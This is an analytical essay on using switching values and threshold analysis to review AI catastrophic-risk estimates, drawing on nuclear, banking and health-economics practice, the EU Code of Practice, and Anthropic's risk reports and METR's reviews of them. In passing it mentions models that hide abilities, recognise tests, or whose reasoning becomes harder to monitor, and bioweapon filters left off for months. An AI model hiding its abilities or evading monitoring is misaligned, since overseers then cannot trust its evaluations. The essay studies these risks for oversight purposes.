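A bank under pressure may also change an assumption instead of its behaviour. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, and the Federal Reserve's review found that the bank's own model had shown it breaching its limits on interest rate risk. The bank then changed its assumption about how long depositors would keep their money there, and the model no longer showed a breach. Although this was not a reverse stress test, it is good evidence for asking about switching values. A supervisor who knew in advance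 how far that assumption had to move to bring the bank back within its limits would have had reason to question the change.

### The records behind these judgements

In all three fields, the organisation that wants approval calculates the switching value, and somebody else judges whether it is believable. That judgement depends on records from outside the calculation. Nuclear reviewers have data on pumps, valves and generators from many plants, and other engineers have reviewed the plants' risk models. The Treasury has Mott MacDonald's figures on how far past projects exceeded their budgets. Bank supervisors know how loans performed in earlier recessions and can compare one bank's assumptions with those of its competitors.

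Reviewers of AI risk estimates have little of this. Their position is closest to that of the officials who assessed the ammonium nitrate rule, because those officials also had to consider rare attacks by people who adapt to new obstacles.

Monitoring is the part of the nuclear system that AI developers could copy soonest. The NRC expects plants to introduce a change in stages when its effects are uncertain, and to track whether equipment performs as the risk model assumed. An AI developer could release a model to a few users first and count how many attempts get past its safeguards, although it could miss some. It could not check the number of capable actors this way, because its records would not include people who have not yet tried anything.

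## What EU rules and AI developers' reports say about distance from the line

Nuclear plant owners must look for the assumptions that would make their results unacceptable, and European AI rules contain a looser version of this duty. In July 2025, the European Commission published a Code of Practice for companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, available online from the Future of Life Institute, covers only the most advanced models, and its drafters assumed that the underlying obligations would apply to about five to 15 companies. Companies that sign the Code must allow for uncertainty when they decide whether a model's risks are acceptable, and they must tell the EU's AI Office what would undermine that decision, but neither duty requires them to give a number.

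### The safety margin

Under Measure 4.1, a developer divides each risk into tiers. It must define the tiers by what a model can do, though it may add risk estimates or other measures. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The line is therefore usually a capability limit, and a model's distance from that limit may be a poor measure of its distance from an unacceptable level of harm.

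The developer must include a safety margin that suits the risk and accounts for three kinds of uncertainty. The risk may change, for example if the model becomes more capable after the assessment. The assessment may be wrong, which is more likely if testers failed to bring out everything the model can do or if similar assessments have been inaccurate in the past. Finally, people may get around the safeguards or switch them off.

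Measure 4.1 doesn't specify how large the margin should be or how to combine the three allowances, and the method of combining them can determine whether a model passes. The invented developer's median estimate has a margin ratio of 5. Suppose the developer allows a factor of 2 for each kind of uncertainty. If all three errors occurred together, the risk would be eight times the estimate, which is over the tolerance line. If the developer treated them as independent lognormal errors, the combined allowance would be 2^√3, or about 3.3, which is below 5, and the model would pass.

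A developer must also judge whether all the risks together are acceptable. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, every developer has to assess at least four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. If each carried a risk of 2 in 10,000 and the line for the total were 1 in 1,000, the margin ratio would be 5 for each risk alone but only 1.25 for the four together. A developer who had only rated each risk "low" could not calculate the total.

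### Conditions that would undermine the decision

Before release, the developer sends the AI Office a report on the model. Measure 7.2 requires this report to justify why the risks are acceptable, detail the safety margins, and list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Measure 7.6 requires the developer to update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification has been materially undermined, for example because a listed condition has occurred.

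The developer says in advance what would change the decision, which resembles reporting switching values. But Measure 3.4 lets developers express risk in words, such as "moderate" or "unlikely", and a developer without a number for the risk can't calculate how far an input would have to move to change the decision.

The invented developer could write either that its justification would fail if the safeguards became much less effective, or that it would fail if more than 10% of attempts got past them. Either statement would seem to satisfy Measure 7.2, but only the second gives the AI Office a figure to compare with monitoring data.

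Even a list of numeric conditions could miss a combination of smaller errors if each condition covered only one input, so the developer would need to add a condition for the total risk.

The conditions also have to be foreseeable, so the list can miss the same kind of danger as the nuclear regulator's search for reasonable alternatives. Measure 7.6 partly makes up for this because serious incidents, near misses, new abilities and evidence that the tests were unrepresentative can also be grounds for an update. Even without such grounds, developers must normally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

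Two other measures could give the AI Office more to work with:

- Measure 7.3 requires a comparison between the risk with safeguards in place and the risk when testers have brought out the model's full abilities. For the invented developer, the risk without safeguards is 50 times the risk with them. If the Office had that ratio, the present failure rate and the margin ratio, it could calculate the 10% switching value itself, using the nuclear formula for a transitional probability.
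- Measure 1.1 requires developers to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have already reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions. This is a distance from the line measured in time. It concerns future models, however, and doesn't show how wrong the assessment of the present one would have to be.

The AI Office should have the list of conditions by the time a model goes on sale. Measure 7.7 allows developers to redact their reports only where national security law requires it. If the Office thinks a developer is acting in good faith, the developer may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but must still send an interim version with the justification and the conditions. CSET notes that developers have to give the public only summaries, and only in limited circumstances.

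### Enforcement in late 2026

Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies must comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET explains that regulators will presume that a company following the Code complies with the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) points out that companies can also show compliance by other means. When the Code came out, OpenAI, Google, Mistral and Anthropic expressed support for it, and Meta said it would not sign.

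The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Three weeks later, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of the most advanced models received extra questions about their Article 55 obligations, which include assessing and reducing risk. Mätzler had found the Office very cooperative before August and sees the requests as a sign that it now expects companies to be ready.

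The AI Office has few people to read the answers. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit has 36 staff, while the experts who led the drafting of the chapter had wanted 100 in the AI safety unit. Numeric margins would help a small team choose which reports to examine closely. American nuclear regulators use the distance from their guideline figures to make that choice about requests, but the AI Office can't easily sort reports that way if one developer writes "low" and another writes "unlikely".

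Even numerical estimates would be hard to compare if companies measured different things. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that methods, baselines and reporting formats for biological risk evaluations differ between developers. Martino Lena (2026) adds in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the Code leaves developers to decide how much justification is enough.

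Martino Lena proposes that the regulator own a public list of the steps at which developers make value judgements. Developers would have to record their choice at each step but could still choose as they liked. One of Martino Lena's examples is OpenAI's decision to count refusals as successes. As explained earlier, this can put a model over a capability limit that it would otherwise stay under.

### Risk ratings in words

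CSET wrote in 2025 that, according to assessments of the leading AI companies, almost none had defined an acceptable level of risk. A reviewer needs such a level to measure how far a risk estimate is from crossing it.

Anthropic's risk reports are some of the most detailed, and they mostly grade risk in words. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the overall risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". In August, it raised its rating for catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models that pursue goals their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". These ratings show that the risk went up, but not whether it doubled or rose tenfold, or how much further it could rise before Anthropic would act differently.

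Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its misalignment rating on eight main claims. One is that severe, pervasive, unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely", and four narrower claims support it. Anthropic's experience with earlier models and its tests of the current ones each suggest that such misalignment is "unlikely". Experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, and a review of how the company trained the current models, each suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely".

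The combined strength of these arguments depends on whether they could all fail for the same reason. Suppose that "unlikely" leaves a 20% chance that an argument is wrong and "somewhat unlikely" leaves 35%. If the arguments failed independently, the chance that all four were wrong would be about 0.5%. If they tended to fail together, it could be as high as 20%. Readers can't tell from the words alone which figure is closer to Anthropic's view.

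Anthropic names ways its assessment could be mistaken. Models might have stronger hidden abilities, or recognise tests more often, than it believes. Their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow, and some misalignment that appears only in certain contexts might be harder to find and more harmful than expected. These come close to the conditions in Measure 7.2, but they would be more useful with quantities, such as the share of tests a model would have to recognise before the rating changed.

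Better tests that could supply those quantities may not be available. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic said it was less confident about an unreleased model than in earlier reports, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered improvements. If every recent model scores near the maximum on a test, the test can't show how far the newest one is from a higher limit.

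The August report also disclosed that Anthropic's filters against helping with biological weapons did not run on conversations with contractors for eleven months, until April 2026, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Under Measure 4.1, the margin should cover switched-off safeguards. In the invented example, the risk would reach the tolerance line if about 8% of attempts went through a channel with no safeguards. Anthropic's equivalent figure would depend on how many contractors wanted to misuse the models, probably far fewer than among the public.

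In an earlier pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) set out more usable conditions for when its conclusions would also apply to a later model. It then found that Claude Opus 4.1 met these conditions, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not. The test is pass-or-fail, so it doesn't measure how far a model is from the line, but readers can use it to tell when the conclusions no longer apply.

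OpenAI made a similar commitment when it released GPT-6 Astra. Martino Lena reports that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, and that OpenAI released it anyway and said it would not accept any further loss of monitorability. A reviewer would need a measure of how well the company could monitor GPT-6 Astra at release to know when that limit had been crossed.

### METR's review of the February report

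Outside reviewers can test whether a conclusion would still hold if some of the evidence were wrong. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and did this for the section on AI systems that automate research. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe was very low because Claude Opus 4.6 was "not at (or very close to)" the point of fully automating research in key fields. The claim that the model was not "very close" to that line depended mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, since most of the company's tests had become too easy for the model.

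METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the survey could not support such a claim. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest probability employees could choose was "<50%". METR pointed out that the probability could be anywhere from 0% to 50% based on those answers alone.

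If "very low" meant 1%, a ceiling of 50% would be fifty times that figure, too high to show it. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%", or letting people write in any percentage. Either change would let people report very low figures, but their answers might still be inaccurate, because METR's own trials had led it to doubt that people can judge how much AI affects their work.

Five of the 16 had at first chosen a higher probability. Anthropic contacted these five and said they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR thought following up only with these five could bias the results towards low risk. It also learned that one of them had never directly said the probability was below 50%, although Anthropic had written that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold. In its original review, METR (2026)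 called this a significant problem and expected Anthropic to correct the wording.

METR also questioned two assumptions behind the argument. The first was Anthropic's assumption that a model unable to automate AI research would be unlikely to automate research in other fields, such as weapons. METR thought this was probably right but wanted evidence. It disagreed more strongly with the second assumption, that only full automation would be dangerous. If AI ran all the experiments while people chose the overall direction, progress could still speed up enormously. The line might therefore be in the wrong place, and measuring a model's distance from it would not show this.

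METR called an issue "critical" if it was severe enough to make METR disagree with Anthropic's main conclusion, and "significant" if it added real uncertainty but not enough for METR to disagree. Grading problems by whether they would change the conclusion is closer to threshold analysis than to the medical ratings in GRADE, which concern the quality of evidence. But METR did not give a number for how far any assumption could move before a significant issue became critical.

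METR found no critical issues and agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on evidence from outside the report. Its own tests had shown the model's limits, and months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report. Part of the decisive evidence, the record of public use, can exist only after release, so nobody could use it to judge a new model in advance or one that a company keeps for internal use.

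### An estimate of 1.97 and a line of 2

By August, Anthropic had a numeric line for this risk, which Cotra (2026) describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Under the company's policy, a model reaches the line when Anthropic sees, or expects to see, its models' abilities improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research, and the increase is plausibly due to AI rather than, for example, more computing power.

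In the public version of its August report, Anthropic described a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It gave METR a more detailed private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

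The switching value was therefore 1.5% away. The factor is the present rate of progress divided by an earlier one, so underestimating the present rate by 1.5%, or overestimating the earlier rate by about as much, would have been enough to hide a crossing. "Not yet by a factor of 2" would also have been true of an estimate of 1.2, for which the switching value would have been 67% away. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, and that seems right.

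Other 2026 estimates of the company's distance from the line vary. Three of those in the table come from Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. They don't all measure exactly the same thing, so they can be compared only roughly.

| Estimate of the speed-up | Factor | Increase needed to reach 2 |
|---|---|---|
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | at least 1.5 | at most 33% |
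| System card for a Claude Haiku model | about 1.7 | 18% |
| The same method with unreleased models included | about 1.9 | 5% |
| Leading indicator in the private August report | 1.97 | 1.5% |

Adding the unreleased models cut the apparent distance by more than two thirds, so outsiders who can test only public models may overestimate how far a company is from its own limit.

METR made a fuller estimate in the autumn and found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. If the uncertainty is lognormal, the middle of that range is 1.97, and the chance that the true factor is above 2 is just under half. With a range this wide, an estimate on either side of the line would be weak evidence about which side the true factor was on.

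People with different access to the evidence reached different conclusions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, believes Anthropic has now crossed it. Anthropic wrote in a filing for investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

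METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. The factor of 2 is an early warning that a company can cross without causing harm, so a margin ratio close to 1 for it is much less alarming than the same ratio for a limit on deaths.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, and it listed what it could and could not discuss. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can't check which interpretation METR chose or how much another would have changed the result.

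The terms of these reviews vary a good deal. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. A reviewer with that access could rerun Anthropic's calculations with different inputs, and might be able to publish the resulting switching values even where the inputs were confidential.

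### Proposed numeric limits

Anthropic's factor of 2 limits the speed of progress rather than the amount of harm. The AI Act also has a numeric threshold, 10²⁵ training operations, but it only identifies which models regulators presume are risky enough for the strictest rules. The experts who led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter warned that hundreds of models might exceed that threshold within a few years, and wanted the Commission to consider measures based on what models can do.

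Proposals to limit harm itself come mostly from researchers, and even these are tentative. Anterola and colleagues used $1 billion a year in added cybercrime losses as a rough benchmark. Gan used a cap on the monthly chance of losing control of AI. Koessler and colleagues collected figures from older industries. Jones and other economists calculated break-even probabilities, but these are not proposed limits, and they vary too widely for a regulator to pick one.

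No AI rule seems to require developers to report numeric switching values. Anterola and colleagues came closest in practice by calculating a 1.5% limit on exposure, though no rule required it. The AI Office could ask for something similar under Measure 7.2 from developers who already estimate risk in numbers, since most of the work is done once the risk model exists. Developers who describe risk only in words would first have to build such a model, and some would probably use guesses as inputs.

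## Whether reviewers should report switching values or central estimates

Without a rule requiring switching values, outside reviewers have to decide whether to ask for them. Calculating them takes little work once a risk model exists, but it is less clear that readers would make better decisions with switching values than with a central estimate.

### Agreeing on a decision without agreeing on the inputs

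Developers and their critics may still agree on whether to release a model even if they never agree on how much uplift it gives. Kalra, Hallegatte and colleagues (2014) recommend looking for this kind of agreement in *Agreeing on Robust Decisions*, a World Bank paper about planning for climate change. Planners usually settle their assumptions before analysing the options, which can lead to bias and deadlock when nobody knows which assumptions are right. Kalra and colleagues propose that analysts instead test every option under many assumptions, find the conditions in which each one fails, and only then ask people to agree on what to do.

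Suppose a developer and a critic both accept the invented example's 20 capable actors and 0.1 chance of trying, but dispute the other two inputs. If they treat their figures as exact, the risk stays under the line of 1 in 1,000 as long as

safeguard failure rate × uplift < 0.001 ÷ (20 × 0.1) = 0.0005.

The developer's figures, 0.02 and 0.005, multiply to 0.0001. A critic who thinks both should be twice as high gets 0.0004. These estimates differ by a factor of four, but both are below the tolerance line of 0.0005, so the developer and the critic would both release the model. A second critic who puts the failure rate at 0.05 and the uplift at 0.02 gets 0.001 and would hold it back. The developer and this critic can then discuss what evidence would show whether the product is above 0.0005.

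A combined limit like this works better in a dispute than a single switching value, which depends on one side's estimates of all the other inputs. Using the developer's estimates, the risk stays within tolerance if up to 10% of attempts get past the safeguards, but that limit falls to 2.5% if uplift is four times as large, as the second critic expects.

Kalra and colleagues rely mostly on case studies, including one in which water planners in southern California tested a plan in 200 possible futures. The case studies show that planners can use the method, but not that it improves their decisions.

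Switching values also expose thin margins, such as the 1.5% that separated one of Anthropic's indicators from its limit in August. They can also commit a developer in advance, because a developer that has said it would reconsider at a 10% failure rate can't easily decide that 12% is fine after measuring it. Koessler and colleagues' argument for fixing tolerance lines in advance is even stronger for an input that staff can monitor than for the risk itself, because nobody can observe a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year.

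### What it is worth to learn an input

A reviewer with little time can go wrong by starting with the input closest to its switching value. Felli and Hazen (1999) give an example in *A Bayesian Approach to Sensitivity Analysis*, where they rework a published comparison of treatments for a throat cancer. Surgery followed by radiation came out best in that comparison, with 108 extra quality-adjusted weeks of life. The original analysts had varied the inputs one or two at a time and judged the choice of treatment sensitive to five of them.

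Felli and Hazen calculated how many weeks a patient would gain on average if doctors knew a given input exactly before choosing a treatment. The gain was less than 1.3 weeks for each of the five inputs. It was largest for the chance of disease-free survival after radiation, which the original analysts had not flagged.

Two options are often almost equally good near the point where their ranking reverses, so choosing the wrong one there does little harm. Measures based only on how likely a decision is to change can therefore greatly exaggerate how much an input matters, as Felli and Hazen argued in *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information* (1998) after comparing methods on three medical problems.

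They prefer the value of information, which is the expected gain from learning an input before deciding. It equals the probability that learning it would change the decision, multiplied by the average gain when it does.

Fenwick, Steuten and colleagues (2020), in *Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions*, illustrate the idea with three treatments and five equally likely possibilities for how well they work. One treatment has the best average, 13 units of health per patient, but another would be better in three of the five possibilities. A doctor who always knew which possibility was true could average 15 units, so perfect knowledge is worth 2 units per patient. For 100 patients a year over five years, with each unit valued at $50,000 and later years discounted, perfect knowledge is worth about $47 million, so research that costs more than that is not worth doing.

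The same calculation works for the hypothetical AI model once its outcomes have dollar values. Suppose the benefits are $10 billion a year and a catastrophe would again cost $10 trillion. Release then breaks even at a risk of 1 in 1,000, which is the tolerance line. The mean risk is 1.7 in 1,000, so the regulator holds the model back and society gets no benefit from it.

Now suppose a perfect trial could reveal the true uplift. There is a 62.5% chance that it would be below 0.0078, its switching value under the mean rule, and the regulator would then release the model. The risk in those cases averages 0.38 in 1,000, an expected loss of $3.8 billion a year, which leaves a net gain of $6.2 billion. The trial is therefore worth

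0.625 × $6.2 billion ≈ $3.9 billion a year.

| Input | Chance that learning it changes the decision | Average yearly gain if it does | Value of learning it, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable actors per year | 21% | $2.3 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Chance that each tries | 39% | $3.8 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Chance of getting past the safeguards | 56% | $5.5 billion | $3.1 billion |
| Uplift | 62% | $6.2 billion | $3.9 billion |
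| All four | 78% | $7.9 billion | $6.1 billion |

Learning the uplift is three times as likely to change the decision as learning the number of actors, but it is eight times as valuable. The four separate values add up to about $9 billion, more than the $6.1 billion for learning everything, because a regulator's gains from learning each input partly overlap. Fenwick and colleagues therefore recommend valuing inputs as a group when one study would cover several of them.

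An input's distance from its switching value matters as much as its uncertainty. If there were one capable actor every five years instead of 20 a year, uplift would be just as uncertain, but the risk would be a hundred times lower. Learning the uplift would then be worth less than $1 million a year. Murray and colleagues suggest using risk models to find both the largest sources of uncertainty and the places where more testing would have the greatest impact, and these can be different inputs.

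Goda and Yamada use the two methods one after the other. An analyst first finds out which inputs are worth learning, then looks for the values at which those inputs would change the decision.

The difficulty with AI is that someone has to put a value on both the catastrophe and the benefits, which many people would rather avoid. Doubling or halving both amounts doesn't affect the ranking, but changing only one moves the break-even point. The calculated value of learning an input is also an upper limit, because no real trial would reveal the input exactly.

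### Why not just report the chance of crossing the line?

A reviewer has to consider how probable a 10% failure rate is to judge whether it is plausible. It therefore seems natural to finish the calculation and report the 22% chance that the invented model's risk is over the tolerance line.

The 22% depends on somebody's judgement about four ranges, and a reader who distrusts one of them can't remove it from the total. A security specialist who knows nothing about biology can still say whether a 10% failure rate is believable.

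This advantage holds only when the other inputs are fixed. Under the mean rule, the switching value for the safeguards is 2.4%, and that figure depends on the ranges for the other three inputs just as much as the 22% does. Switching values are also little use to readers who have no idea which values are plausible, as the misreading of E-values showed. So it makes sense to publish both the 22%, for readers who accept the ranges, and the switching values, for readers who want to apply their own.

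### When people disagree about the line

A switching value depends on a tolerance line, and people can disagree about the line even more than about the inputs. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits on the yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people. Across industries and countries, the limits ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, a factor of 100,000.

In the invented example, the risk would cross a line of 1 in 10,000 if more than 1% of attempts got past the safeguards, so the developer's median estimate of 2% would already put it over. With a line of 1 in 100, the switching value would be 100%, so the risk would only just reach the line even if the developer had no safeguards.

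A reviewer could give switching values for two or three tolerance lines. But a reader with another line in mind needs the central estimate, because it is the switching value of the line itself, the point at which moving the line changes the verdict. The invented model passes on its median if the line is above 0.2 in 1,000, and on its mean if it is above 1.7 in 1,000.

### How bad a crossing would be, and what the total is

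A switching value marks where a model goes from passing to failing, but readers also need to know how badly it might fail. Health economists chart this as the expected loss from choosing each treatment. *Methods for Communicating the Impact of Parameter Uncertainty* compares these curves with ones that plot the probability that each treatment is the best choice, which don't account for the size of a mistake.

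For AI, a reviewer could report the average risk in the cases where it exceeds the limit. In the invented example, this average is about 7 in 1,000, seven times the limit. A few extreme combinations of inputs raise it above the typical case of 3.3 in 1,000 described earlier. Another model with a median of 0.45 in 1,000 and half the log standard deviation would have the same 22% chance of exceeding the limit, but its average in those cases would be only about 2 in 1,000.

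Central estimates are also the only figures that regulators can add up. Five developers could each accurately report a margin ratio of 5 on the mean, even though their combined risk is exactly at a tolerance line meant to cover all of them. The regulator could give each developer a fifth of the allowed risk and recalculate the switching values, but it would need the estimates to know that this was necessary.

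Koessler and colleagues also point out that if a company measures risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same units, it can divide its safety spending consistently between them. This works even without a tolerance line, but it doesn't work with switching values, because a company can't compare a failure rate of 10% with a count of 100 attackers.

These are good reasons to keep the central estimate in every review. It should be the mean, since medians don't add up.

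### How developers could game the figures

If reviewers look at how far each input is from its switching value, a developer can increase those distances without learning anything new. In the invented example, uplift has a log standard deviation of 1.4 and is 1.15 standard deviations from its switching value. If the developer rewrites uplift as a product of n factors, one for each stage of an attack, with equal medians and independent errors, each factor is √n times as many standard deviations from its switching value as uplift was.

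| Factors | Median of each | Switching value of each | Distance of each, in standard deviations | Joint distance for the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.025 | 1.15 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.071 | 0.35 | 1.63 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.27 | none (it would be 1.33) | 2.30 | 0.78 |

With four factors, the developer could accurately write that no error in any one of them would bring the risk to the line, because a probability can't reach 1.33. Uplift would still be as uncertain as before. The joint distance doesn't change, because its formula adds the squares of the log standard deviations, and four factors at 0.7 together contribute as much as one at 1.4. A reviewer who always asks for the joint distance won't be misled by this.

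Splitting is more dangerous when the errors are linked. Suppose the same experts estimated all four factors, and were either too high on all of them or too low on all of them. Linked errors add up directly, so uplift's log standard deviation of 1.4 is split into only 0.35 for each factor. If the developer then simulates the four factors as independent, perhaps by accident, uplift appears to have a log standard deviation of 0.7, half the true figure. The joint distance rises to 0.96 and the chance of being over the line falls to 17%. The mean risk drops from 1.7 to 0.8 in 1,000, so a model that should have failed passes.

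Reviewers can't simply forbid splitting, because Koessler and colleagues' remedy of using separate assessors for separate steps of an attack depends on it. It is better to also ask the experts for a range for uplift as a whole. If they say the overall estimate could be wrong by a factor of 10 in either direction, but the combined parts imply a factor of only 3.2, the developer has probably ignored a link between the parts.

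A developer can also give an input no range at all. Fenwick and colleagues warn that excluding an input from the uncertainty analysis because it has little evidence amounts to assuming that its value is known exactly. The inputs with the least evidence most need a wide range. Fixing uplift at 0.005 would lower the invented model's mean risk to 0.6 in 1,000, and the model would pass.

Ranges are often too narrow even when nobody has a reason to cheat. Kalra and colleagues describe a yearly survey that asks economists to forecast growth in the US economy. Between 1993 and 2010, actual growth fell outside the survey's 90% range in six of 18 years, when it should have done so in about two. Those economists forecast the same quantity every year and soon found out whether they were right, but experts on AI catastrophes get no such practice.

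A developer can also raise the margin ratio by changing the structure of the model. Adding a step that attackers complete half the time halves the estimate and doubles the ratio to 10. This is legitimate if the step is real and the other figures don't already allow for it. But if the experts had the whole attack in mind when they estimated uplift, adding the step counts the same obstacle twice. A reviewer should check what each expert was asked.

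Finally, developers who dislike their numbers can use words instead. *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* (Thaler, Toma and Wang, 2024) reports two experiments on how people pass on numerical estimates. In one, participants told others about the probabilities of abstract events, and in the other, academics described the results of economics papers to government policymakers. Both groups used language strategically to persuade the people they were informing. A developer could do the same by writing in a risk report that uplift is "well below the level of concern".

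It would help if the developer and reviewer agreed on the inputs, and how they combine, before anyone had an estimate. Someone other than the developer should also choose the range for each input, or at least rerun the model with ranges of their own.

### A reviewer's table

A reviewer could fit the main results for the invented example on one page, starting with the inputs.

| Input | Central value (median) | Evidence range (90%) | Switching value, others at medians | Is it in the range? | Switching value, mean rule |
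|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable actors per year | 20 | 9 to 46 | 100 | no | 13 |
| Chance that each tries | 0.1 | 0.03 to 0.37 | 0.5 | no | 0.081 |
| Chance of getting past the safeguards | 0.02 | 0.003 to 0.14 | 0.10 | yes | 0.024 |
| Uplift | 0.005 | 0.0005 to 0.05 | 0.025 | yes | 0.0078 |

All four switching values under the mean rule are inside the evidence ranges. The rest of the page covers the estimate as a whole.

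| Whole estimate | Result |
|---|---|
| Tolerance line | 1 in 1,000 a year |
| Median risk | 0.2 in 1,000 |
| Mean risk | 1.7 in 1,000 |
| Joint distance | 0.78 standard deviations (22% chance of being over the line) |
| Average risk if over the line | 7 in 1,000 |
| Joint distance if omissions make the true risk three times the modelled risk | 0.25 standard deviations (40% chance of being over the line) |

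The factor of three in the last row is close to the factor Benjamin and colleagues found for the Space Shuttle before its 87th flight. A reviewer could choose another factor, but would have to state it.

Someone who saw only the median would probably release this model. With only the mean, they would hold it back, as the mean rule requires, but would not know what evidence could change that decision.

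With the table, that person could tell the developer that a better count of capable actors won't be enough unless the count is below 13. Confirming that uplift is 0.005 would lower the mean to 0.6 in 1,000, which is under the line, but tripling that figure to allow for omitted risks gives 1.9 in 1,000, which is over it. If the developer also confirmed that the safeguards let 2% of attempts through, the mean would be 0.9 in 1,000 with the allowance included, and the model would narrowly pass. The developer therefore needs evidence on both inputs, which the estimate alone would not have shown.

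### How people read such figures

No published experiment seems to have tested whether people make better decisions with switching values than with central estimates, though researchers have tested some related ways of presenting uncertainty.

Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017), in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, asked participants to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery, using a tool that presented either scenarios or forecasts. Both groups explored the options in much the same way, but those who saw scenarios more often chose strategies that performed well across the whole range of uncertainty, probably because they paid more attention to the worst cases. Switching values might have a similar effect, but they don't describe a future as scenarios do. The extra caution may also be unwelcome if the worst cases are very unlikely.

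Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, studied computer-generated descriptions of the conditions in which a policy fails, which are closer to switching values. In two experiments, people preferred descriptions that were made simpler and more accurate by combining several inputs, but mainly when those inputs were similar in kind. That is a problem for a limit such as "failure rate times uplift below 0.0005", since safeguards and uplift are quite different. Experts interviewed for the study found descriptions written without the computer method easier to understand, but thought the computer-generated ones were more useful for choosing between options.

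Versteeg, Goettsch and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 people about the reports of a US organisation that assesses the value of new drugs, in *A multi-stakeholder survey on communicating cost-effectiveness uncertainties to stakeholders*. Sixteen of the 18 who answered the relevant question found the sensitivity, scenario and threshold analyses understandable, but only nine of 17 thought the reports explained clearly how assumptions affected the results. Some respondents wanted less emphasis on point estimates and threshold analysis, and more on testing assumptions.

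The survey didn't test whether respondents understood the analyses correctly. Most of them were also very familiar with this kind of work, so politicians or journalists would probably find the analyses harder to understand.

There is better evidence that readers can cope with a range around an estimate. In *Anchors aweigh*, McMahon, Naylor and colleagues tested several ways for central banks to present uncertain forecasts to experts and the public. Fan charts, which show a forecast widening into a range over time, were well understood and best conveyed both the forecast and its uncertainty. In a second experiment with 1,600 people in the UK, single-figure forecasts anchored people's expectations only marginally more than fan charts did.

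Researchers could easily run a direct test for AI reviews by planting an error in one of the inputs, giving one group of reviewers a central estimate and another the full table, and comparing how often each group found the error. Murray and colleagues did something similar with their three falsified probabilities, but with a single reviewer and no comparison group.
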